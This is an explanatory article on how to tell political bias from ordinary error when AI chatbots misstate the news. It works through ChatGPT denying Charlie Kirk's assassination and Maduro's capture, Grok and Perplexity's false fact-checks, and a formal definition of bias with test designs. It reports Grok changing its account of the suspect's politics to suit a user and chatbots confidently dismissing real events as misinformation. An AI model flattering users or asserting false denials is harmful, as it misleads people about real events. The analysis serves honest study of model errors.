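# Telling political bias from ordinary error when AI models get facts wrong

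## Why can one false answer about politics have several causes?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok sometimes get the news wrong. They give the wrong date, credit a quotation to the wrong person, or say that a real event never happened. When the subject is politics, critics often read such an error as bias, meaning that the system favours one party. They may sometimes be right, but a chatbot with no political slant can give the same false answer, word for word, because its information is old or because it never looked anything up. Even a glaring error fits several explanations, so finding the cause takes comparisons with other questions, other events and other settings.

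On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, at Utah Valley University. Researchers at the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group that monitors the press and technology companies for liberal bias, asked ChatGPT about the assassination on four consecutive days in December. The group wrote in early 2026 that ChatGPT had repeatedly answered that there had been no such assassination. This is a false denial, a claim that a real event did not happen.

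Accounts differ on the date of the answers. The group's researcher Michael Morris wrote about them on 9 January 2026, and the summary of his post on the Media Research Center's *Charlie Kirk* page dates them to early December. Fox News dates them to January, probably because the group published them then. Fox also reports that ChatGPT declared that no credible evidence or reporting supported the claim.

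The Media Research Center concluded that the answers showed bias. Its president, David Bozell, told Fox News that nobody could consider such products neutral any longer. Part of the group's complaint is that ChatGPT found sources for an accusation against a Republican official but none for the killing of a conservative. The group wrote that, in the same period, ChatGPT cited sources including Reuters and Al Jazeera to support a claim that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had "double-tapped" drug boats, meaning he had them struck a second time. The group calls that claim incorrect.

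The article leaves out most of what a reader would need to test that conclusion. It does not give the wording of the question, the version of ChatGPT, or the search setting, and it reports no answers about comparable events. Getting the same answer on four days makes a one-off fluke unlikely, but it does not show that the cause was political. If the researchers put the same question to the same version with the same settings, any stable cause would have produced the same answer each time. ChatGPT also told Ruthie Blum, a columnist at the news agency JNS, that nobody had assassinated Kirk, after she asked it for debunked stories that had spread following the murder. The error was therefore probably not a quirk of one group's account, but her example does not show what caused it either.

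### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until its predictions are good. They then fix those settings and release the model. Anything the model can state about the world without outside help comes from patterns that training left in those settings.

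A language model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Suppose the cutoff falls before Charlie Kirk's assassination in September 2025, and a user asks whether someone assassinated him. The training data contains years of articles in which Kirk gives speeches and runs an organisation, but no report of his death. It probably also contains many false rumours about the deaths of famous people, along with articles correcting them. A reply that treats the assassination as another rumour is therefore a likely continuation. The right reply would be that the event may be too recent for the model to have any record of it, but predicting likely text doesn't guarantee that reply.

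A model's knowledge also doesn't stop cleanly at its training cutoff. Events from the last months before the cutoff have had little time to gather coverage, so the model may get one right and miss another, which can look like selective denial. Howling Infinite's blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a conversation in which ChatGPT had information about events in Iran and eventually accepted that Sanae Takaichi had become Japan's prime minister, but kept insisting that Nicolás Maduro was still president of Venezuela. Another chatbot, Claude, suggested that the amount of training text near the cutoff might explain the pattern. This is a reasonable guess, but Claude has no access to ChatGPT's training data.

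A system can also answer by retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents when the question is asked and answering from them. The system first decides whether the question calls for a search. If it does, the system writes a query, receives a set of pages, and adds text from them to the model's input. The model then writes a reply, usually with citations. Each step can fail. The search may never run, the query may miss the relevant pages, the pages may be false or out of date, or the model may contradict the pages it received.

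The same product can be months out of date on one question and current on the next, even on the same day. Often, users can tell which kind of answer they have only by whether it includes citations.

The second-strike accusation in the Hegseth question surfaced in the press in late November 2025, more than two months after Kirk's death. If the age of the training data were the whole explanation, ChatGPT should have done worse on Hegseth than on Kirk. The group can therefore say that recency alone does not explain the difference. But an answer that cites news reports about something so recent almost certainly came from a search. If no search ran on the Kirk question, that would be enough to explain why the answers differed. It would still be unclear why the system searched in one case and not in the other. The wording of the two questions could explain it, and so, in principle, could their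 politics.

### Two comparison cases

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Maduro. Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT denied both the capture and the invasion. It then suggested reasons someone might be confused, including sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

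*Wired* described the false answers as expected behaviour given the cutoff, a view Columbia Journalism Review disputed later in January. The version of ChatGPT in question had a cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have included the attack. But when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. Retraining is unlikely to explain a change within two days. The old training data made the error possible, and the lack of a search left it uncorrected. The comparison is imperfect because two more days of coverage had accumulated and the Tow Center may not have matched *Wired*'s settings exactly. It is still better evidence about cause than anything published on the Kirk denials, because the question stayed the same and the answer changed when ChatGPT ran a search.

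It is hard to tell which political side the Maduro error favored. A Republican administration had carried out the operation, so one critic could say that ChatGPT was withholding a success from President Trump, and another that it was shielding him from the charge of having invaded a country. There is little evidence for either reading. ChatGPT dismissed the Maduro story as probable misinformation, much as it had dismissed the Kirk story for lack of credible reporting. That tone sounds like a cover-up to someone who knows the event took place, but in the Maduro case an ordinary search was enough to produce the right answer.

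The other comparison also concerns Kirk, but it involves different chatbots in the first hours and days after the shooting. The killer was still at large, and NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) describes people on social media turning to chatbots to find out what was true. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that when a user asked whether Kirk could have survived the shot, Grok replied that Kirk "takes the roast in stride with a laugh". Grok then said that the video was a "meme edit" and that Kirk was fine. It later acknowledged that officials had confirmed the death, but Futurism found that it then reversed itself, writing that Kirk was alive and that no credible reports said otherwise. The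 Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that Perplexity's account on X described Kirk as "still alive" a day after the killing.

Grok makes it hard to infer the motive behind a false denial from the politics of the company that built the model. Musk has pitched Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Fox News itself contrasts the Democratic ties of executives at OpenAI and Anthropic with Musk, whom it calls a Trump ally. If a denial of Kirk's death shows hostility to conservatives when it comes from ChatGPT, the same denial should also show it when it comes from Grok, and few people would accept that.

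This argument is limited because a model's political lean, which is its measured closeness to one side's opinions, can go against its owner's politics. The circumstances also differed. Grok was answering amid many contradictory posts, some of them jokes, while ChatGPT was answering three months later, when a search would have found thousands of settled reports. Grok's errors therefore don't explain ChatGPT's, but they show that a system can falsely deny this event even when its maker had no evident reason to want it to.

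A training cutoff alone cannot explain Grok's reversal, because the cutoff does not change back and forth within a few days. If Grok acknowledged the death and then denied it, something that varied between exchanges must have played a part: the posts it retrieved, the wording of the question, or chance in the generation of text. Perplexity also made an error, even though it is built to search the web. A model with access to current pages can still falsely deny an event when the pages are confused or the model misreads them.

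### The candidate causes

Six explanations cover most of what critics and defenders of these systems have proposed. Each predicts different behavior from ChatGPT when someone varies the Kirk question.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What it predicts for the Kirk question |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | The training data ends before the event. | With search off, the same version also misses other news of September 2025, including sport and weather. |
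| Search not run | The system could have looked the event up but answered from training alone. | The denial comes without citations, and a request to search the web removes it. |
| Poor sources | The search returns false, outdated or joking pages. | The denial repeats errors found in the retrieved pages, and better pages correct it. |
| Caution about politics | Training meant to curb rumours and inflammatory claims makes the model evasive on sensitive subjects. | The model also evades or denies violence against Democrats, and does better on uncontroversial news of the same age. |
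| Asker effect | Cues about who is asking change the answer. | The answer shifts when the user professes different politics and the question stays the same. |
| Political lean | The model's closeness to one side's opinions tilts its factual answers. | The model denies Kirk's killing but confirms that of a comparable Democrat, with date, coverage, wording and search all equal. |

The last prediction is deliberately demanding, because even a natural comparison can involve more than a difference in party. Melissa Hortman, the Democratic legislator whom a gunman killed in Minnesota in June 2025, was less famous than Kirk. Fewer outlets covered her killing, and it took place three months earlier. Each of these is a confound, a second difference between the compared cases that could produce the result by itself. If ChatGPT confirmed one death and denied the other, the victim's party would be only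 one possible reason.

Poor sources can cause a false answer that looks like political bias. *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, relays an NPR investigation which found that ChatGPT had cited fake local news sites promoting Democrats ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The resulting answers would favour Democrats even if the model had no political preference, as long as someone had built the sites and the search ranked them well. A network promoting Republicans could exploit the same weakness.

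After the Kirk shooting, Grok changed its account of the suspect's politics when a user suggested a different one, according to The Blaze, which drew on a CBS News report. This may have been sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy would not explain the December denials well unless the researchers' wording or account history had invited a denial, and the group's article gives no sign of that.

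Deliberate adjustments in training can also produce factual errors that people see as political. In 2024 Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures, including ones of America's Founding Fathers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says this may have resulted from overcorrecting for racial bias in training. The Media Research Center cites the same episode as a sign of slant. If the Brookings account is right, a choice about values led to false output, and not every such error is a neutral malfunction. The Brookings explanation is persuasive because pressure towards diverse images would produce them even where the history was not diverse. Nobody has set out a comparable mechanism for the Kirk denials. Anyone who blames political lean would have to explain why closeness to liberal opinion would lead a model to deny that a conservative had been killed, when liberal news outlets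 reported the killing at length.

On present evidence, the most likely explanation for the December answers is that the model had an old training cutoff and did not run a search. If the researchers were using a version with the September 2024 cutoff, or an earlier one, the killing happened about a year after its training data ended. The same product made the same kind of mistake about Maduro a few weeks later and got the answer right when it searched. But this explanation is an inference from a similar case, and a transcript showing whether the December answers included citations would be strong evidence for or against it.

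Several of the six causes can also contribute to the same false answer. A training cutoff produces a confident false denial only when retrieval also fails. Political lean could in theory affect retrieval, if a system searched more readily for accusations against one party than for news that aroused sympathy for it. Each answer would then have an ordinary technical explanation, but the pattern across many answers would still favour one side. That is the most serious version of the Media Research Center's complaint. One question about Kirk and one about Hegseth are far too few to confirm it or rule it out.

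### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different fix. If the search did not run, the developer has to change the conditions that trigger one, or train the model to say when an event may be too recent for its training data. Poor sources call for better ranking and filtering. If the model is too cautious, developers need to change how they train it to handle sensitive subjects, and if its answers change with who is asking, they need to reduce sycophancy. Only political lean calls for rebalancing the opinions a model expresses. That would not have prevented the denials of Maduro's capture, because a centrist model with a 2024 cutoff and no search would still have had no record of it. Conversely, a developer who turns on search for every question about current events may stop those denials but leave a political slant that shows up in other answers.

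Federal purchasing rules in the United States make a similar distinction. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 guidance, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

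The rules govern what agencies buy, not what ChatGPT tells the public, but the Kirk answer shows how a model can breach the truthfulness principle without necessarily breaching the neutrality one. A model that denies a well-documented assassination fails the test of truthfulness whatever the cause. It would have come much closer to passing if it had said that its information might be out of date. Whether the same answer also breaches neutrality depends on its cause, because that principle covers only what is done "intentionally". An outdated model that did not search would not breach it, but a developer who had trained the model to play down violence against conservatives would. An agency could not tell which had happened by reading the answer.

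## What would make a factual error politically biased?

A factual error is politically biased to the extent that the model would have been less likely to make it if the same fact had helped or harmed the other party, with the model's knowledge, the evidence available to it and the difficulty of the question unchanged. For example, a critic who blames bias for ChatGPT's denial of Charlie Kirk's death is claiming that ChatGPT would have been more likely to confirm the killing of an equally well-known liberal.

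As a difference between two probabilities, the definition reads:

B = P(E | v, k, s, d) − P(E | v′, k, s, d)

- P(E | …) is the probability of a wrong answer under the conditions after the bar. Chatbots generate text partly by chance, so one question can produce right and wrong answers, and this is the share of wrong ones over many tries.
- v is the fact's partisan valence, meaning which party it helps or harms. v′ is the valence with the parties exchanged.
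- k is what the model learned about the event in training.
- s is the evidence the system fetched when the user asked, which may be none.
- d is the difficulty of the question, including its wording and how much the event resembles a common hoax.

B runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the party made no difference. Suppose ChatGPT denied a conservative's killing in 30 of 100 fresh conversations, and would have denied a liberal's killing in 10 of 100 with everything else equal. B would be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. At least 20 of the 30 denials would then be due to party, but nobody could tell which ones, because all 30 would look alike. So the definition applies to a model's tendency to make an error, and only indirectly to a single answer.

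If the model's training data ended in 2024 and no search ran, k and s are empty for both killings. The model would probably deny both about equally often, so B would be close to zero however bad the answer was. B might not be exactly zero, because a model with no record of either event could still treat claims about one party's victims as rumours more often than claims about the other's, which would count as bias.

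The second probability is for an event that never happened, the September 2025 attack with a liberal victim, so it can't be measured directly. A tester has to approximate it with a similar real event or with a question that swaps the parties' roles.

### Error rate, error direction and intent

A model's error rate is how often it is wrong, and its error direction is which side its wrong answers favour. People often say "biased" when they mean that a model makes more mistakes about one party, but that is a difference in error rate, which can occur with or without a difference in direction. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions about Republicans wrong and 20 of 100 about Democrats. The error rates match, but if 18 of the mistakes about Republicans are unflattering and 18 of the mistakes about Democrats are flattering, the errors favour Democrats. If the chatbot instead made 30 mistakes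 about one party and 10 about the other, half of them flattering in each case, the error rates would differ widely but the errors would favour neither party.

An error on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scandal took place, can lean only one way, which depends on whether the true answer is good or bad for the party involved. Denying a real scandal, for example, helps that party. Errors on other questions can lean either way. A chatbot asked how many jobs a governor's programme created may answer too high or too low, so a tester has to calculate B separately for errors that favour the governor and errors that don't.

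Intent is a fact about the people who develop a model, and it can differ from how the model behaves. A model can pick up a partisan tendency from its training text without anyone at the company wanting it, and a developer can try to instil one and fail. Evidence of intent would come from training instructions, internal messages or the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. A large B would be a reason to look for that evidence, but it wouldn't establish intent. Intent matters for the federal purchasing rules because their neutrality principle depends on it.

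Political lean is separate from factual error. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measured "issue bias", which it defines as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue, by asking models for essays, articles and other texts on 212 political issues. A model can show this bias by supporting gun control in every essay without stating anything false. It can also get the date of a gun law wrong without favouring either side.

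### Direct and total effects

The definition holds knowledge and evidence fixed, so it captures only the direct effect of party: what the model does differently because of whom the fact helps. Party can also matter by a longer route. If newspapers gave less space to one party's scandals, the model would have less text to learn from and would make more mistakes about them. If one party's supporters ran more fake news sites, a search would return more false pages in that party's favour. The total effect adds these routes to the direct one:

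T = P(E | v) − P(E | v′)

Here nothing but the valence is fixed, and knowledge, evidence and difficulty take whatever values they would have had in each case.

A made-up example shows how far B and T can diverge. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of widely covered events and 40% of thinly covered ones, whichever party they concern. Wide coverage went to 80% of the events that matter to the first party and 50% of those that matter to the second. The model will then be wrong about 16% of the first party's events and 25% of the second's, a gap of nine percentage points, even though party has no effect on its errors at either level of coverage.

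Equal overall error rates don't show that a model is unbiased either. If the model were nine percentage points more likely to make an error on each event involving the better-covered party, the difference in coverage would offset that bias, and both parties would have an error rate of 25%.

A candidate whose record a chatbot keeps getting wrong has good reason to care about the total effect, because voters see the same false answer whether it comes from the model or from a shortage of local reporting. The developer needs to know how much each cause contributes, because retraining the model to treat the parties alike would not fix a gap in accuracy that comes from uneven coverage. If editors neglected one party's stories for partisan reasons, that gap is arguably also a political bias, which the chatbot passes on but did not create.

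Some differences between cases should not be counted in either effect. For example, Charlie Kirk was more famous than Melissa Hortman, but not because he was a conservative. In another pair of cases, the Democrat could just as easily be the more famous one.

### Verdicts on Grok and Perplexity

The largest body of evidence on how chatbots judge partisan claims comes from X, where users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate when it came from a Republican-leaning account.

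A verdict of "inaccurate" is correct when the post is false, so this result can't be entered into the formula until someone knows which posts were false. Without that information, it doesn't establish bias, even though two products from different companies, one of them Elon Musk's, seem to be harder on Republicans.

A base rate is how common something is in a group before any model judges it, in this case the share of each party's posts that are false. Suppose 40% of party A's posts are false and 20% of party B's are, and that a checker catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, regardless of party.

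| Share of each party's posts | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False | 40% | 20% |
| Rated inaccurate by the checker | 38% | 24% |
| True but rated inaccurate | 6% | 8% |
| False but rated accurate | 8% | 4% |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 14% | 12% |

The checker treats the two parties identically when true posts are compared with true posts and false posts with false posts. It wrongly flags 10% of each party's true posts and misses 20% of each party's false ones. Yet both parties can use correct figures to complain about it. Party A can say that the checker flags its posts far more often and makes more mistakes about them. Party B can reply that more of its own posts are wrongly flagged, and that party A gets away with twice as many falsehoods.

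Different base rates of false posts don't rule out bias. If party A's posts are false more often than party B's, a checker could improve its overall accuracy by using the author's party as a clue. It would then flag true posts by party A's members more often than true posts by party B's. Under the definition, this is bias despite the gain in accuracy, because the verdict on the same claim would change with the author's party.

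Users' choice of posts can also affect the results. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about posts by Republicans, and Rand wrote on social media that Republicans were about twice as likely to be the target. Twice as many requests would, on their own, double the number of "inaccurate" verdicts but not change the share of posts rated inaccurate, which is what the study found to differ. The choice of posts could affect that share only if users also chose differently within each party, for example by asking about the wildest Republican posts and more ordinary Democratic ones.

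Selection can greatly affect such shares. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Professional fact-checkers at 39 organisations, who choose their own claims, rated only 8% true. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers and rated 73.7% of claims true. The direction of selection can also differ within a single platform. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reviews research which found that the volunteers who write X's fact-checking notes more often pick posts by Republicans, while users who request notes disproportionately pick posts by Democrats.

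Direct evidence on bias would come from comparing how often the bots were wrong about similar posts from each party. Ratings by three hired fact-checkers provide a rough standard of accuracy. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found agreement of 57.9% for the model Grok-3, against 59.3% among the fact-checkers. These figures suggest that the bots agreed with the fact-checkers nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. They provide little evidence about partisan bias, because an overall rate can hide mistakes that fall mostly on one side, and splitting 188 posts by party would leave too few to detect anything but a large difference.

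### Are the base rates really different?

The best-known case for a base-rate explanation predates these bots. In 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues published a *Nature* study of 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) reports that Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group by July 2021. Conservatives had long cited gaps like this as proof of partisan moderation.

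The researchers had also recorded which news sites each user linked to in the month before the election. The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A company that suspended people for spreading misinformation, whatever their politics, would therefore have suspended more of the Trump group. Nobody outside Twitter knows why each account was suspended, so the study does not show that Twitter worked this way. The researchers conclude only that unequal sanctions do not show whether a company is biased. Rand, a co-author, added that the same would hold if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often.

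Someone had to decide which sites were low-quality. If journalists and fact-checkers lean left, their ratings could too, and a platform that followed those ratings would look neutral while enforcing that slant. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* raises this objection. To address it, the researchers had a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats rate the sites for trustworthiness, then repeated the analysis with only the Republicans' ratings. Trump supporters still shared far more links to low-quality sites.

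That answers much of the objection, but a rating for a whole site is a crude guide to any one article, and few of the posts that people now ask Grok about are just links to one of the 60 rated sites. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, got closer to individual claims by using Community Notes, the volunteer system on X. A note counts as helpful only when raters who usually disagree with each other both approve of it. Posts by Republicans received 60% of the 218,382 proposed notes and 70% of the 19,569 that raters found helpful. They received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats, although a random sample suggested that Democrats posted more on X overall.

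The rise from 60% to 70% is the most telling result because it suggests that Democratic volunteers were not simply targeting Republicans. If they had been, the need for agreement across the divide should have weeded out their weaker notes and narrowed the gap rather than widened it. However, volunteers still choose which posts to examine, and they leave most alone. Wack and Warren found that 84% of the posts users had queried with Grok received no note of any kind.

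Together, these studies make it likely that Republicans and Democrats posted inaccurate claims on X at different rates in the years covered, and that this difference explains at least part of the gap in the bots' verdicts. It is unknown whether it explains the whole gap, because none of the studies tested whether Grok or Perplexity gave the same rating to equally accurate posts from both parties.

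A slanted standard would also be a problem for B, because testers identify errors by comparing answers with a standard. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, so an error meant a disagreement with PolitiFact. If a fact-checker were wrong about 10% of claims that favour Republicans and 2% of claims that favour Democrats, a flawless model's error rate would appear eight percentage points higher on the claims that favour Republicans. A model that made all the same mistakes as the fact-checker would score perfectly and look unbiased. Disputes over who decides what is true therefore affect a test least when it uses facts that neither party contests, such as whether somebody died or how a legislator voted.

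### A neutral shortcut can produce unequal errors

Votes in the European Parliament are facts of that kind, and they show how a model might do worse on one political group without favoring another. Yang, Han and Baldwin (*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave five models a debate topic and a member's speech, and asked them to predict whether the member voted for or against the proposal. The test set contained 774 votes for and 774 against. When the researchers withheld the speech from GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both predicted "for" almost every time and were right about half the time.

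Outside a balanced test, "for" is a sensible guess, since 88% of votes were in favour in the benchmark's training data, which keeps the real proportions. But a model that always guesses "for" will be wrong about a group exactly as often as that group votes against. If one group opposes 10% of proposals and another opposes 60%, the model's error rates for them will be 10% and 60%, even though its guesses don't depend on ideology.

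In *ParlAI Vote*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in models' explanations of their wrong predictions about two right-wing groups, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Identity and Democracy (ID). The most common mistake was relying on keywords. Models took "national sovereignty" as a sign of a vote against and "climate" as a sign of a vote for, even when the speaker used the words to argue the opposite. They also read hostile criticism as a wish for improvements, and defaulted to "for" when unsure. A model's explanation may not describe how it actually reached its answer, but the test without speeches independently supports the finding that models default to "for".

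Lin and colleagues say that the two right-wing groups, the ECR and ID, suffered the largest drops in accuracy. The benchmark's own figures contradict this. Without being told the speaker's group, GPT-4o was right about 84% of ECR votes and 86% of ID votes, compared with 75% for the far-left group and 66% for the Greens. In all five models, the group with the lowest accuracy was on the left. Some models were less accurate on right-wing groups than on the centre, most clearly Llama, which scored 54% on the ECR and 86% on the liberal group Renew.

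The default guess may still have caused more errors for the right than for the left. ID members supply about 6% of the training speeches, where votes against are rare, but 16% of the test speeches, where half the votes are against. This suggests that they vote against unusually often. If so, other mistakes must have outweighed the default. Yang and colleagues describe a mistake in the opposite direction, in which GPT-4o took a speaker's complaint about slow implementation as a vote against, when the speaker had voted for. That shortcut would cause more errors for groups that criticise proposals and then support them. A plausible neutral mechanism is therefore not enough to predict which side will be misclassified more overall, so researchers have to count the errors.

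The same benchmark includes a test much closer to the definition of B, though for gender instead of party. The researchers told each model the speaker's gender, then reversed it without changing the speech. GPT-4o's accuracy barely moved, from 83.85% to 83.79%, while Mistral-Large's fell from 76.95% to 73.50%. For political groups, they only added the correct group's name, which raised Gemini's accuracy on the ECR from 76% to 87%. This suggests that many of Gemini's errors came from missing information. Reversing the group would be harder to interpret than reversing gender, because a speaker's group is real evidence about how they voted, and even an unbiased model should use it. But the speaker's group is hardly evidence of whether a well-documented killing took place, so if changing the group changed a model's answer to that question, there would be much stronger grounds for calling the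 error political.

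## What can matched nonpolitical events show?

A tester who suspects that politics caused a chatbot to falsely deny an event can start by matching each political event in the test with a nonpolitical one, such as a celebrity's death, an earthquake, a sports result or a company's collapse. The two events should have happened at about the same time, received similar amounts of coverage across similarly wide areas, and been equally clear-cut and equally hard to believe beforehand. The tester asks about both in the same form, using the same version of the chatbot and the same search setting. If the chatbot denies the nonpolitical events nearly as often, most of its denials of political events can be explained without politics.

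Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control. Lipsitch and colleagues borrowed it from laboratory biology in *Negative controls* (2010). Laboratory researchers repeat an experiment without its key ingredient to check that the result disappears. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes an example from outside the laboratory, a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the gap was almost the same before the season started, when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. The likely reason is that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

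In a test of chatbots, political lean corresponds to the vaccine, and denials of nonpolitical events correspond to hospital stays before the flu season. A lean toward one party should not make a model deny that a volcano erupted. An old training cutoff or a search that never ran could cause that error as easily as it could cause the denial of an assassination.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid control, both from Lipsitch's work. The suspected cause must have no effect on the control, and the control must be open to the same other sources of error. Either condition can fail here. A hurricane stops being nonpolitical once the parties argue about the federal response. Less obviously, a developer who trains a model to doubt political rumours may make it doubt all breaking news. Denials would then rise for both political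 and nonpolitical events, and the comparison would make the developer's choice about politics look like ordinary error.

The second condition is the reason for matching, but nobody can fully verify that a match meets it. Researchers often assume it without giving reasons. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the errors of the main comparison. Researchers studying chatbots could do better by publishing their reasons for each pair.

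### Why improbability matters

A model that has no record of an event and runs no search can judge a report of it only by how plausible it sounds. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had GPT-4o-mini play various US adults and rate how believable it found claims about events after its training cutoff, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the model reported some general knowledge of the topic, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones. When it reported no reliable factual basis, the gap was only 0.28 points. A briefing on the persuasion tricks common in misinformation, with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false, widened that smaller gap by 1.38 points, although it contained no facts about the events. Wording can evidently sway a model that has little other information, so a tester should word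 both questions in a pair equally plainly.

Models can judge real news to be fabricated even when it has no political content. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed four models passages of genuine market news from after their cutoffs and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models labeled 46% of the passages fabricated, with rates from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. Ordinary questions about the news would probably produce fewer such verdicts, because the question in this study raised the possibility of fabrication. But a model that rejects half of the political news it sees may also reject half of all recent news, and only testing the same model on nonpolitical news can show whether it does.

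Google's Gemini 3 has shown the same doubt about political and nonpolitical news. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes the model's reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model treated search results about Donald Trump's second term as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When the user asked about the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation. According to the post, the final answers were nearly always reasonable, and one frustrated user picked these few examples. But it is hard to see a partisan motive for doubting a list of software. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an even plainer case, in which the model, while offline, refused to accept what year it was and accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery.

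These cases show that models doubt recent news in general. There is less evidence that they doubt startling news more, and most of it comes from researchers' analyses of individual errors. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model that judged videos by their content alone labeled a real construction accident fake on the grounds that an impalement on a steel bar was "highly improbable". A second system, which could look for outside evidence, found none for an event and treated that as proof that the event had not happened.

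*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that researchers had trained on invented facts, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. A model that gave the new answer when it replied directly sometimes labelled the fact "fictional" when it reasoned step by step, and went back to what it had learned earlier. Rejecting the claim about Japan is sensible, but the same behavior would produce a false denial if a startling fact were true.

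Political events that make headlines are often surprising, so even a model with no political slant would probably deny more assassinations and coups than scheduled sports finals. Robert Redford was world-famous and died within a week of Charlie Kirk, but he was 89, so his death was less surprising than Kirk's. The daylight theft of jewels from the Louvre in October 2025 is a closer match for improbability, but a worse match in other respects because nobody died. No single pair will match on everything, which is one reason to use many pairs.

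To measure how improbable the events are, a tester could ask a politically balanced group to rate short descriptions of them, with the names removed, before anyone runs the model. The tester could use bookmakers' odds for sports results and elections. The tester should not use ratings from the model under test. If a political slant led the model to rate attacks on one party's politicians as less likely, matching on those ratings would remove the bias the study was meant to detect.

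### Coverage, date and type of news

The best evidence on coverage comes from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), which tested 36 models on 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. A model counted as recognising an event if it could state a specific, correct fact that the question had not given away. The average recognition rate was 61% for the tenth of events with the fewest English Wikipedia page views and 95% for the tenth with the most. The models said they didn't know 12% of the time for the first group and 1% for the second, so the remaining 27% and 4% of answers were wrong or too vague to count. Poor matching on coverage could therefore produce a large gap between political and nonpolitical events even without political bias.

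Peak attention mattered much more than duration for whether models recognised an event. A scandal that gets modest coverage for a year is thus a poor match for a plane crash that dominates the news for three days, even if both pages get the same number of views. At equal attention, models recognised events from 2023 about 13 percentage points less often than events from 2021, and events in South and Southeast Asia about 7 points less often than events in English-speaking North America and Oceania. Testers therefore have to match events on date and region as well as on volume of attention.

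Page views explained just under 40% of the variation in recognition, so two events with equal views can still differ a good deal in difficulty. Page views can also understate an event's size when readers split their attention between pages, such as one about a killing and another about the protests that followed. Li and Shi found that page views agreed only partly with a separate database of news coverage, with a correlation of 0.33, so a careful tester would use both.

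News coverage of an event after a model's training cutoff can help the model only through search. In tests for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), several broadcasters asked who the Pope was. RNZ (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered "Francis" after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Few events that year received more coverage. The answer was out of date rather than a false denial, because nobody had asked whether Francis was dead. A tester who paired "Who is the Pope?" with "Did someone assassinate this politician?" would be comparing two different kinds of mistake.

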